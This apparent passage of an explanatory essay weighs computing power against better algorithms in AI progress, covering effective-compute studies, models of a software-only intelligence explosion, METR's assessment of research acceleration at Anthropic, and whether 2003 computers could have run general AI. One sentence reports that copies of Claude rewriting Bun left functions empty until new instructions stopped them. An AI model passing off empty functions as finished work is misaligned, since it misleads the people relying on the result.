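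Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, disagreed. He told Patel in February 2026 that he still believed, as he had written in 2017, that clever new methods mattered little compared with the amount of computation, the amount and variety of data, and a training goal that keeps working at larger scales. He had a commercial interest in this view, as Sutskever and LeCun had in the opposite one, because each was raising money for a different approach.

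In 2026, about six months after Sutskever's interview, copies of Claude rewrote Bun's half a million lines of code. This counts against any suggestion that language models had reached their limit, but it does not show that size was enough. Since 2024 companies have added a stage of training in which a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and the training strengthens whatever led to right answers. Applying this to language models on a large scale was new, and it also turns computation into ability, as Sutton recommended. Companies publish too little about their newest models for outsiders to work out how much of the improvement came from this stage and how much from larger networks and more text.

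A rewrite also hardly tests what Sutton and Sutskever object to. The copies of Claude could use Bun's tests to find their mistakes, and few jobs have anything similar. Even so, Sumner had to write new instructions to stop them from leaving functions empty. A person who made that mistake once would probably have remembered it on the next project, and Sutton wants machines that learn from their work in the same way.

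## How much later progress came from better programs

For models whose developers published enough detail, researchers have estimated how much of the improvement came from better programs and how much from more computation. They choose a level of performance, such as an error rate on a standard set of photographs, and work out how much computation each year's best method needs to reach it. They measure algorithmic progress by how much that amount falls. Hippke ran a modern chess program at the speed of a 1994 PC to measure this progress in the computation used to play. Studies of neural networks mostly measure it in the computation used for training.

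### Effective compute

Researchers combine the two causes in a single number, effective compute, which is the physical computation used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the method relative to an older one. Suppose a company trains a model, then later trains another with 16 times as much computation and a method that needs only an eighth as much for the same result. The new model has 16 × 8 = 128 times the effective compute of the old one, so matching it with the old method would have taken 128 times the computation used for the first model.

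Because the two factors multiply, the natural way to divide the credit is to count doublings. A factor of 16 is four doublings and a factor of 8 is three, so in this example computers contributed four-sevenths of the progress and better programs three-sevenths, or 43 percent.

### Measurements up to 2024

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, collected past results from six fields for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The fields, as listed in MIRI's *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released*, were chess and Go programs, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, some forms of machine learning, finding values that make a long logical formula true, and mixed integer programming, which looks for the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers. Grace found that gains from better programs were roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from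 hardware. Counted in doublings, better programs therefore accounted for roughly a third to a half of the total improvement.

The improvements were mostly small and formed fairly smooth curves, whereas one would expect sudden jumps if these fields had been waiting for a few great ideas. But the data were noisy, and the choice of fields may have exaggerated how much programs improved. AI Impacts warns that mixed integer programming attracted attention only after its performance had improved so much, and that progress on other optimisation problems was less consistent.

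Hernandez and Brown (2020) found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that training an image-recognition network to AlexNet's level of accuracy took 1/44 as much computation in 2019 as in 2012. The computation needed had halved about every 15 months. If computing power had doubled every two years, it would have grown only 11-fold over the same period.

Most of the researchers who heard this figure thought it surprisingly high, but Hernandez and Brown suspected that it greatly understated progress. It covers only the computation needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy, which programs could already do in 2012. Nobody could then reach the accuracy of the best networks of 2019, so there is no earlier amount of computation to compare with theirs, though the methods of 2012 might have needed an astronomical amount. This is a serious limitation for the debate of 2003, because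 McCarthy wanted ideas that would let programs do new things, and the figure doesn't count that kind of progress.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. The paper fitted scaling laws with added terms for the date, which allowed a newer model to do better than an older one of the same size. The computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which gives the factor of 8 in two years used in the example above. But growth in computation contributed more to the improvement than better methods did.

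The 95 percent confidence interval for the halving time runs from about 5 to 14 months, and the difference compounds. Over ten years, a halving every 5 months multiplies efficiency by about 17 million, while a halving every 14 months multiplies it by about 380.

### Which inventions produced the gains

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace the gains to particular inventions. They put the total Ho's team found at a factor of 22,000. They also mention an argument by Parker Whitfill, an economist at MIT, that this figure may be about ten times too high, because models with better methods also tended to use more computation.

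Gundlach and colleagues trained small transformers and undid one improvement at a time to see how much more computation the network then needed. Most improvements had reduced computation by less than a factor of two. Together they reduced it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 expected from multiplying the separate reductions, so their effects partly overlapped. After adding published estimates for untested inventions, such as better selection of training text, the team could explain a factor of about 76, which left most of the factor of 22,000 unexplained.

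They found much of the rest by training networks of several sizes and comparing transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text one word at a time. An LSTM needed about eight times as much computation as a transformer to reach a fairly poor loss, and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

The gap widens because the two networks follow different scaling laws. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove falls in proportion to *C*^(−*a*) for the old network, where *C* is the computation, and to *C*^(−*b*) for the new one, with *b* larger than *a*. To match the old network's loss at *C*, the new one needs computation proportional to *C*^(*a*/*b*). The saving is *C* divided by that amount, so it grows in proportion to *C*^(1 − *a*/*b*). If *a*/*b* were 0.8, every thousandfold increase in computation would make the saving about four times larger, without any improvement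 to the program.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the scale of notable models in 2023. At that scale, the change from LSTMs to transformers cuts the computation needed by a factor of 352. DeepMind's correction to the balance between network size and amount of text cuts it by another factor of 3.7, and the improvements that work equally well at any scale cut it by 2.6. The combined reduction is a factor of about 3,360. Measured in doublings, 88 percent of it comes from the first two changes, whose value depends on scale.

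The extrapolation is very long. The largest transformers in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the fitted curves begin at 10¹⁶ FLOP, about a millionth of the 2023 figure. A small error in the slope for LSTMs would change the factor of 352 a lot, and researchers have never tuned large LSTMs as carefully as transformers. The total is also 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better training text might explain part of the difference. Patel and Han, whom Gundlach and colleagues cite in their 2026 revision, argued in September 2026 that progress in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, was coming mostly from data. It is hard to say whether better data should count as a better program.

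The analysis stops at 2023, so it leaves out later training that teaches models to reason at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that this training improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining computation would have, though such models cost more to run.

Small users gained much less. For someone limited to 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten years of better programs may have given only a 20-fold gain, compared with 32-fold from Moore's law. A 2003 PC could have done about that much computation in four months, so most of the efficiency that AI companies gained would not have helped on it.

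### Why there is no clean split

If a program's value depends on the size of the computer, its share of the credit for progress depends on whether the program or the computer is counted first. Suppose a new program is worth a tenfold increase in computation on a small computer, and a hundredfold increase on a computer a thousand times as powerful. If the program comes first, it adds a factor of 10 and the computer then adds a factor of 10,000. If the computer comes first, it adds a factor of 1,000 and the program then adds a factor of 100. Effective compute grows 100,000-fold either way, but counted in factors of ten, the program gets 20 percent of the credit when it comes first and 40 percent when it comes second. Both answers are valid because part of the gain requires both the new program and the larger computer.

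The measured rate of progress also depends on which older method is used for comparison. In a mixture-of-experts model, only part of the network processes each token, which saves about half the computation at any size. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of such models, each larger than the last but otherwise the same. The efficiency of the series grows by 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary transformers. A published rate of algorithmic progress can therefore be high even in years when no new methods were invented.

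Finding improvements also takes computing power. Kaplan and his colleagues recommended networks that were too large for their training text, and later researchers attributed the mistake partly to the small networks in those experiments. At the sizes Kaplan's team tested, their rule and DeepMind's later one do about equally well, and the difference becomes clear only in larger models. A researcher without a large computer would have had little reason to prefer DeepMind's rule. Some methods may even do worse than their rivals in small models and better in large ones, just as the ranking of Banko and Brill's methods changed with the amount of text. Researchers who test only small models would reject such a method.

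Spending on computing power also depended on better programs. Companies bought so much computing power partly because transformers made good use of it. With only LSTMs, each additional dollar would have bought a smaller improvement, and companies would probably have spent less.

The usual estimates attribute between a third and a half of the progress to better programs. They are good evidence that neither programs nor computing power was negligible, but poor evidence for any particular percentage. The credit also can't be divided neatly between the two camps of 2003. Moravec could point out that the transformer improved results far more on the fast computers of 2023 than it would have on slow ones. McCarthy's side could answer that faster computers running LSTMs would have achieved much less.

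### Whether research effort can replace computing power

AI now does part of the research that improves AI. By 2025, for example, Google DeepMind's agent AlphaEvolve had found procedures that cut a language model's training time by 1 percent. If better models find better methods, which produce still better models, progress might accelerate without additional computers. People call this possibility a software-only intelligence explosion. Whether it could happen depends on how well extra thinking can make up for fewer experiments.

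Hanson had put much the same question to Moravec in 1998. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to answer it, using a formula that economists often apply to labour and machinery:

*F* = [*γK*^*r* + (1 − *γ*)*L*^*r*]^(1/*r*), where *r* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

*F* is the effective amount of research, *K* the computing power available for experiments, *L* the amount of research labour, and *γ* the weight given to computing power. The important number is *σ*, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If *σ* is exactly 1, the formula becomes *F* = *K*^*γ* × *L*^(1 − *γ*).

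The table gives both inputs equal weight and shows what happens to the amount of research if labour grows while computing power stays the same:

| *σ* | Ten times the labour | A thousand times the labour | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times the research | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 2.7 times | 8.3 times | 16 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | none |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 266 times | none |

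When *σ* is below 1, adding researchers soon leaves them with too few experiments to work with, and even an unlimited number can't raise the total above a fixed limit.

Whitfill and Wu then let the quality of methods, *A*, grow at the rate *θ* × *A*^*φ* × *F*^*λ*. The constant *θ* sets the speed, *λ* is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work, and *φ* describes how hard ideas are to find. When *φ* is below 1, each percentage gain takes more research than the last. Once AI can replace human researchers completely, better methods let the same computers run more copies of it, so *L* grows along with *A*.

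If *σ* is above 1, this loop leads to an explosion when *φ* + *λ* is greater than 1, which Whitfill and Wu think possible. If *σ* is below 1, the ceiling on *F* prevents an explosion unless *φ* alone is greater than 1. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because ideas would then get easier to find so quickly that a fixed number of human researchers could produce an explosion by themselves.

To estimate *σ*, they looked at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond to such a change by using much more computing power per employee, computing power and researchers must be easy to substitute for each other. The resulting estimate was 2.58.

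The answer changed completely when they counted experiments instead of computing power. To learn whether an idea works in its largest models, a company has to test it on a model nearly as large. Those models grew faster than the price of computation fell, so each experiment became more expensive. This version gave an estimate of −0.10 for *σ*. The economic model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from 0, at which extra researchers are useless unless they also get more experiments.

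Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and took many of the wages from job advertisements and salary websites. They did not know how much computing power the companies had spent on research, so they set it at a third of the amount spent on training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this means assuming the number of large experiments never changed, which could badly distort the second estimate.

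A shortage of human labour may also hold back research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists it alongside shortages of computation for experiments, for training, and for running the AI that does the research. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the elasticity of substitution (*σ*) between research tasks is below 1, so speeding up the automated tasks helps less and less until AI learns to do the rest. But this model deliberately leaves out the possibility that a shortage of computing power delays experiments.

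### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic let METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, examine its research from the inside for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks there, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computation and staffing. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

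They measured this with Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many tests on one scale. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own.

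Outsiders can't check the most important evidence. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the information METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge whether a shortage of computing power was delaying experiments.

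*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why AI must be speeding up the researchers by much more than a factor of two if METR is right. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Suppose that computation and better programs each contributed half of the growth in effective compute before the acceleration. If computation keeps growing as before, programs have to improve three times as fast to double total growth, because 1 + 1 has to become 1 + 3. Cotra allows for programs improving two to three times as fast. She assumes that labour and experiments matter equally and that *σ* is 1, so research labour has to grow by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. She raises this to perhaps ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

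The agreement is encouraging, but people's informal reports of their own productivity are weak evidence, and Cotra's calculation relies on an assumed value of *σ*. With equal weights and a *σ* of 0.5, no amount of labour could triple the speed of research.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the result rules out the strong bottleneck some economists had expected, because progress roughly doubled when labour grew faster but computing power did not. He thinks a bottleneck could still appear later, and the table shows how easily that could happen. METR's data are too uncertain to distinguish a *σ* of 0.8, which limits how much research extra labour can produce, from a *σ* of 1, which sets no limit. At ten times the labour, the first gives 2.7 times the research and the second gives 3.2 times.

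Davidson's argument depends on how much computing power Anthropic gave its researchers for experiments, which is separate from what it used to train its models. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers work faster has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more computing power. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, who discussed the effects of Anthropic's model Mythos in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. In this formula, progress in software is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Quadrupling labour alone makes progress 2.1 times as fast, while quadrupling both makes it four times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that if Anthropic increased both together, AI's share of the acceleration falls from METR's 80 percent to less than half.

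He infers the extra computing power from the incentive, and METR did not verify how Anthropic divided its computers among uses. If he is right, researchers working with AI had to run more experiments to make their extra speed worthwhile, and METR's result is much weaker evidence on whether labour can replace computing power than Davidson thinks.

Some of the acceleration in the field came from people finding a better way to train and run models, rather than from AI systems doing research or from additional experiments. The new models reasoned at length before answering, which also used more computation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared them with models that do not reason this way. On three of four measures, the reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast, while the fourth measure showed no acceleration. METR likewise thought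 that causes other than AI had influenced the acceleration at Anthropic in late 2025.

Nobody has yet observed what happens when AI improves programs while the supply of computers stays fixed. Anthropic's training computation kept growing throughout the period METR studied, even if no faster than before. Davidson accepts that if much of the progress comes from methods that work only at larger scales, progress could slow greatly once computation stopped growing.

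## Whether the computers of 2003 could have run a general AI

McCarthy's claim that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough is also about what better programs could do with a fixed supply of computers. The claim is easier to examine for the computers of 2003, which were much faster. But "fast enough" could mean fast enough to run a general AI, to train one, or to let researchers find the right program, and these take very different amounts of computing.

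Training a neural network can take far more computation than running it. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. A 2003 PC doing a billion operations a second would have needed ten seconds to classify a picture and more than 300 years to train the network.

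### Training on the fastest computer of 2003

The fastest computer of 2003 was Japan's Earth Simulator, which NEC built to run global climate models. *No. 1 system from June 2002 to June 2004*, a page from the supercomputer-ranking organisation TOP500, says it cost 60 billion yen and had 5,120 processors and 10 terabytes of memory. TOP500 lists its sustained speed on a standard test as 35,860 billion floating-point operations (FLOP) per second, or about 3.6 × 10¹³. A year has about 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds, so the machine could have done about 1.13 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year.

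Running a language model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, and training it takes about 6. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, therefore took about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP to train. OpenAI did not publish enough information to calculate the figure for GPT-2 in the same way, but outside estimates are around 2 × 10²¹. Our World in Data lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶, the highest estimate for any model. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) cites a statement by Anthropic that its leading models mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and often considerably less.

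| Model | Training computation | Time on the Earth Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP | about 1.8 years |
| GPT-3 (2020) | about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP | about 280 years |
| A model at Anthropic's limit (2026) | 10²⁶ FLOP | about 88,000 years |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | about 830,000 years |

The figures for recent models could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. Epoch AI, for example, puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and calls its estimate speculative. An error of that size hardly matters when the answer is in the tens of thousands of years.

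These times leave out some practical problems, though memory would probably not have been one. Training takes roughly 16 bytes per parameter to store the parameter itself, its gradient and two running averages that help set the step size. GPT-3 would have needed 2.8 terabytes, plus room for intermediate results, and the Earth Simulator had 10 terabytes.

The processors also have to exchange results. THOCP, a website on the history of computing, lists the speed of the network connecting the machine's 640 nodes as 12.3 gigabytes, presumably per second. The gradients of a 3-billion-parameter model take up 12 gigabytes, so exchanging them after each step would have taken a few seconds, compared with about four minutes to compute a step of half a million tokens. The network looks adequate even though engineers would also have had to split the model across several nodes, since each had only 16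 gigabytes of memory.

Real programs run more slowly than the standard test. The Earth Simulator ran a model of the atmosphere at 26.6 trillion operations a second, about three-quarters of its speed on the test. At that rate, training GPT-2 would have taken nearly two and a half years.

It is harder to say whether there was enough text. GPT-3's training text was about 300 times as long as Banko and Brill's billion-word collection, which was unusually large for 2001. Google searched about three billion web pages in 2003, so at a few hundred words per page, that much raw text probably existed. But much of it was repetitive or useless, and nobody had collected and cleaned it to train a model.

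GPT-2 was also a poor use of so much computation by later standards. DeepMind's correction implies about 20 tokens of text per parameter. At that ratio, a year on the Earth Simulator would have been enough to train a model with 3 billion parameters on about 60 billion tokens. That model would probably have been better than GPT-2, but training it would still have used less than a two-hundredth of the computation used to train GPT-3.

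Nobody would have started a 280-year training run, because waiting for faster computers would have produced the model sooner. If the speed of computers at a given price doubled every year, the quickest way to train GPT-3 would have been to wait about seven and a half years, buy a new machine for another 60 billion yen and train for 17 months. The model would have been ready in 2012. Epoch AI uses a similar argument to estimate how long a training run can usefully last.

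Researchers can now test fairly cheaply what a year on the Earth Simulator could have produced, because a single high-end AI chip from 2023 does that much computation in about a month. They would have to use no more than 1.13 × 10²¹ FLOP, use only text that existed in 2003, and get no help from larger models. A very capable system would show that the Earth Simulator was fast enough for someone who already knew today's methods.

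### Running a finished model

The Earth Simulator could have run much larger models than it could have trained. At four bytes per parameter, GPT-3 takes up 700 gigabytes, and the machine could in theory have run it at about 100 tokens a second. Companies do not publish the sizes of their strongest models, but a model with a trillion parameters would also have fitted into memory and run at up to 18 tokens a second. If it reasoned for 10,000 tokens before answering, each answer would have taken at least nine minutes. The real speed would have been lower, because processors spend a lot of time waiting for one another when a model writes a single text one token at a time.

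If the strongest models of 2026 count as general AI, the fastest computer of 2003 could probably have run one, slowly. People disagree about whether they count, partly because these models don't keep learning from their work as a person does. That computer also cost 60 billion yen, while McCarthy was talking about ordinary computers.

A PC of 2003 typically had 256 or 512 megabytes of memory, less than a ten-thousandth of the Earth Simulator's. Memory matters because a computer running a language model has to read the model's parameters again for every token. According to point.free's *A 10 year old Xeon is all you need*, the speed of reading from memory is the limiting resource in running language models. If the model doesn't fit into memory, the computer has to fetch part of it from the hard disk for every token, which is far slower.

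Several people have tried recent models on old computers. EXO Labs' *Running Llama on Windows 98* describes tests on a Pentium II PC with 128 megabytes of memory, bought on eBay for £118.88. SupraLabs reports that a user ran one of its small models on an old Athlon processor. The software engineer Andrew Rossignol used a 2005 laptop with a 1.5-gigahertz processor and a gigabyte of memory, according to MacRumors' *Software Engineer Runs Generative AI on 20-Year-Old PowerBook G4* (2025). Rocky (2026), in *An overseas YouTuber tested running a local LLM*, describes a test on a Pentium 4 from 2006. Findley (2026), in *Running Gemma 4 26B at 5 tokens/sec on a 13-year-old Xeon*, used a server that cost him less than $300.

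| Computer | Model | Parameters | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentium II, 128 MB | stories260K | 260,000 | 39 |
| Pentium II, 128 MB | stories15M | 15 million | 1.0 |
| Athlon | Supra-50M-Instruct | 50 million | 1.3 |
| PowerBook G4 (2005), 1 GB | TinyStories | 110 million | 0.88 |
| Pentium 4 (2006), 8 GB | Llama 3.2 3B | 3 billion | 0.21 |
| Server with two Xeon processors (2013) | Gemma 4 26B | 26 billion | 5.2 |

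The Pentium 4 took 33 minutes to answer the question "What's a Pentium 4?" Its clock speed of 3.2 gigahertz matched the fastest Pentium 4 on sale in 2003, but the machine had 8 gigabytes of memory, which hardly any PC had that year. EXO Labs also estimated that the Pentium II would run Llama 3.2 1B, a model with a billion parameters, at 0.0093 tokens a second, or three hours for a 100-token answer. The whole model would not fit into memory, so EXO Labs based this estimate on running part of it and measuring the speed of the disk.

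The models that ran easily could do very little. The stories models write simple tales in the vocabulary of a small child. *Dev squeezes an AI language model onto a floppy* (Tyson, 2026) reports that Tiny 2.1, which has 367,000 parameters, needs only 540 kilobytes of memory and runs on PCs with a 486DX, a processor from 1989. Its developer trained it on 3,500 facts. *We've Found the Only Good AI Chatbot* (Landymore, 2026) reports that it correctly answers that whales are mammals and that Alexander Graham Bell invented the telephone. It also answers that 17 times 23 is 96 and, with a stated confidence of 100 percent, that the king of France was "Antarce Newton".

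The smallest models of 2026 that can hold a conversation are about a thousand times larger than Tiny 2.1. *A practical guide to running LLMs on budget hardware* tests five models with 350 million to 1.5 billion parameters. At about four bits per parameter, the smallest takes up roughly 200 megabytes, so it would fit in a PC with 512 megabytes of memory. If speed falls in proportion to size, the Pentium 4 would run it at nearly two tokens a second. A good PC of 2003 could therefore have run a program that chats at about the speed of a fast typist, which would have impressed researchers at the time. But the program's writing can be clumsy, as in the story it wrote for the guide, which begins "Milo the cat lived in Milo's tiny, fussy home." Models of this size also get many facts wrong and lose track of tasks that take many steps, so they are far from general AI.

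Small language models take little computing power to run, but much more to train. Meta trained the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on up to 9 trillion tokens, and used larger models to help teach it. The training would have taken the Earth Simulator nearly fifty years, even without counting the computation for those larger models.

To test whether a computer of 2003 could run a general AI, someone would have to give the best program that fits in its memory many kinds of new tasks and as much time as it needs. If the program learned to do them about as well as people, that would show that the computer could run a general AI. If it failed, a better program might still succeed, so the test is worth repeating as small models improve.

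### How little computation might be enough

Nobody can say how good the best possible small program would be. McCarthy pointed out that no general method can prove that a program is the shortest, or even close to the shortest, that produces a given result. Speed matters more than length here, but nobody knows how to prove a useful lower limit on the speed general AI needs. Researchers have instead used the brain as evidence to estimate how much computation would be enough.

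Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for his estimate. The method he trusts most starts from the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between its cells. If each synapse passes on 0.1 to 1 signal per second, and a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, the computer must do 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10²¹ is necessary.

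Moravec's estimate corresponds to about 10¹⁴, which is inside this range. Carlsmith gives less weight to Moravec's method because the retina differs from the rest of the brain and recent neural-network models of retinal cells suggest the retina may do more computing than Moravec assumed. He also warns that his own numbers are rough and that neuroscientists have reached no consensus.

The Earth Simulator was a few times faster than the bottom of Carlsmith's range, but 28 times too slow for 10¹⁵ operations per second. A PC of 2003 could do perhaps 10⁹ to 10¹⁰, at least a thousand times too few even for the bottom of the range. McCarthy could still be right, because Carlsmith estimated how much computing power would be enough, and a program that works differently from the brain might need much less. But to run on a 2003 PC, McCarthy's program would have to be thousands of times more efficient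 than a reasonable imitation of the brain, and to run on a computer from the 1970s it would have to be more efficient still.

Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain's methods might be used in AI, argued for a lower figure in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He regards 10¹⁴ FLOP per second as a very conservative upper limit on the computing power a machine would need to do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. Like Moravec, he thinks that a programmer who understood what brain cells achieve would not have to imitate every step. He compares this to imitating a Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. A program that reproduced the console perfectly could barely keep up on a 3-gigahertz PC, but 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s could play the same games well enough, with a few corrections for particular titles.

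He gave a 75 percent chance that a single gaming PC of 2023 would be enough to run such a machine at human speed. That PC's graphics card can do 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, a little over twice the sustained speed of the Earth Simulator, the fastest computer of 2003. If he is right, the Earth Simulator could have run a general AI at about half human speed or better, though an ordinary PC of the time would have been far slower.

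The memory part of his estimate is less certain. He first thought that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes, then raised the limit to 100 after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. If he is wrong and a computer has to store something for every synapse, it might need 10 to 100 terabytes, more than the Earth Simulator had. The AI researcher Jacob Cannell objected that using memories compressed so tightly would take extra computation. Cannell thinks training would take about a thousand graphics cards to provide enough memory.

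Byrnes also expects training to need relatively little computation. Raising a child to be a competent engineer by age 20 takes about 20 times as much brain activity as the engineer's next year of work. For language models, he cites an estimate by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, that training takes several hundred million times as much computation as running the model for a year. Twenty years at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second comes to about 6.3 × 10²² FLOP, which would still have taken the Earth Simulator 56 years. Byrnes was more optimistic in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), where he guessed that training would need a thousandth of the computation that companies were using for language models in 2022. Their largest models took somewhere between 2 × 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so this would be about 2 to 18 years on the Earth Simulator.

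All of this assumes a method that nobody has found. Byrnes calls it a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and thinks that language models lack it, so companies make up for it with enormous amounts of computation and engineering. His evidence is the cortex, which he describes as a fairly uniform learning system of about 100 million similar units that starts with random connections. The genome that specifies it is small, and little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet the human brain produced farming, science and rockets without any change in its design.

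The cortex shows that some learning method works with about 20 watts and twenty years of experience. It is weaker evidence that the method is simple enough for people to discover, or that it would need little computing power on a computer, which is built very differently from a brain. As Byrnes acknowledges, nobody knows how the cortex works, so his figures for what an efficient version would need are guesses about an unknown program.

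Byrnes's critics ask why, with so much money at stake, nobody has found such a method. Byrnes concedes that very profitable breakthroughs seldom take years to be made once they are possible, but he cites wheels on suitcases as an exception. He also points out that researchers were confused about cause and effect for decades, until the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others found a simple way to reason about it. These cases show that people can overlook a simple idea for a long time, though probably far fewer people were trying to improve suitcases than are now looking for a better learning method.

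Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, made a claim closer to McCarthy's. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* quotes him as saying that a superintelligence could probably run a human-level mind on a 286, a processor from 1982. Byrnes found no written argument for this. He doubts that the 16 megabytes of memory a 286 can address are enough, and he cites an objection that even a few operations on each pixel of a video image would overwhelm the processor. Yudkowsky also said he would not be surprised if people could eventually run general AI on a 1995 home computer, but he did not know whether getting close would take them a hundred years or a thousand.

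### Whether anyone could have found the program

If someone wrote a general AI tomorrow that ran on a 2003 PC, McCarthy would have been right that the PC was fast enough. But the PC could have been capable of running that program all along without anyone having a practical way to find it. There are about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible programs of just one kilobyte, so nobody can find a good one by trying them all. People need a theory to guide what they write, or experiments to check whether they are getting closer.

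McCarthy hoped for a theory, but researchers ran experiments instead. AI companies still depend on experiments, and spend a lot of their computing power on them to find out which methods work. The news site Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who says companies want to be sure that their methods are right before they pay for a large training run. Carlsmith describes training as a way to turn computation and data into software that people wouldn't otherwise know how to make. On that view, training is part of finding the program, so a computer that is too slow for training is also too slow to find the program.

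The transformer helps show how much the computers of 2003 would have limited researchers. Its inventors at Google estimated that training the smaller version in their 2017 paper took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The Earth Simulator could have done this in about a day, while a PC doing a billion operations a second would have needed a century. So for a team with access to a supercomputer, the obstacle would have been the missing idea. If they had thought of the transformer in 2003, they could have tested it and seen that it translated well. But AI researchers seldom had access to supercomputers, and on their own machines they could have tried only much smaller versions.

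Researchers in 2003 would not have learned from a successful translation program that they were on the way to general AI. People began to take that possibility more seriously when GPT-3 learned new tasks from a few examples, which GPT-2 mostly could not do. The Earth Simulator could have trained GPT-2 in about two years, but training GPT-3 would have taken 280 years. Researchers would have had to believe in the method without seeing the result that later persuaded many people.

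The small models that run on old computers do not show that people could have found them in 2003. Landymore reports that the developer of Tiny 2.1 used Anthropic's Fable 5.2 to write it and Opus 5.5 to train it, so even a program that fits on a floppy disk depended on some of the largest models of 2026. If AI one day discovers Byrnes's simple method, that method will also have depended on large models.

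Researchers could get some evidence by checking which of the main AI inventions of the past twenty years show a clear advantage in tests small enough for the machines of 2003. Transformers probably do, since Gundlach and colleagues found that even small ones needed much less computation than older networks, but DeepMind's better balance between network size and the amount of training text probably doesn't.

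A more ambitious experiment would be to train an AI only on text from before 2003, limit its experiments to the computing power a laboratory had that year, and ask it to invent better learning methods. If it invented something like the transformer, that would show that experiments on those computers could have led to the idea, though perhaps only after far more work than people could have done. If it failed, the result would be inconclusive, because the AI might just be a worse researcher than the people of 2003.
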